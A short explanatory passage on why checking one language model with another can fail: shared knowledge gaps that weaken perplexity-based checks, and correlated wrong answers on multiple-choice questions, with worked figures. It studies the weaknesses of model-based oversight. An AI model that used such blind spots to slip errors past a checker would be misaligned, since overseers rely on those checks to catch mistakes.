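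Checking one model with another fails when both lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where their accuracies differed by one percentage point, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana recommend using the first model's uncertainty instead in such cases, but someone without labelled examples may not be able to identify them.

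A misleading question can also lead both models to the same wrong answer. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option 67% of the time. Suppose the first model is wrong on a question with four options and the second has a 60% chance of being right. If the second model's errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would repeat the first model's error 0.4 × 1/3 = 13% of the time. With a 67% match rate, it would do so 0.4 × 0.67 = 27% of the time.
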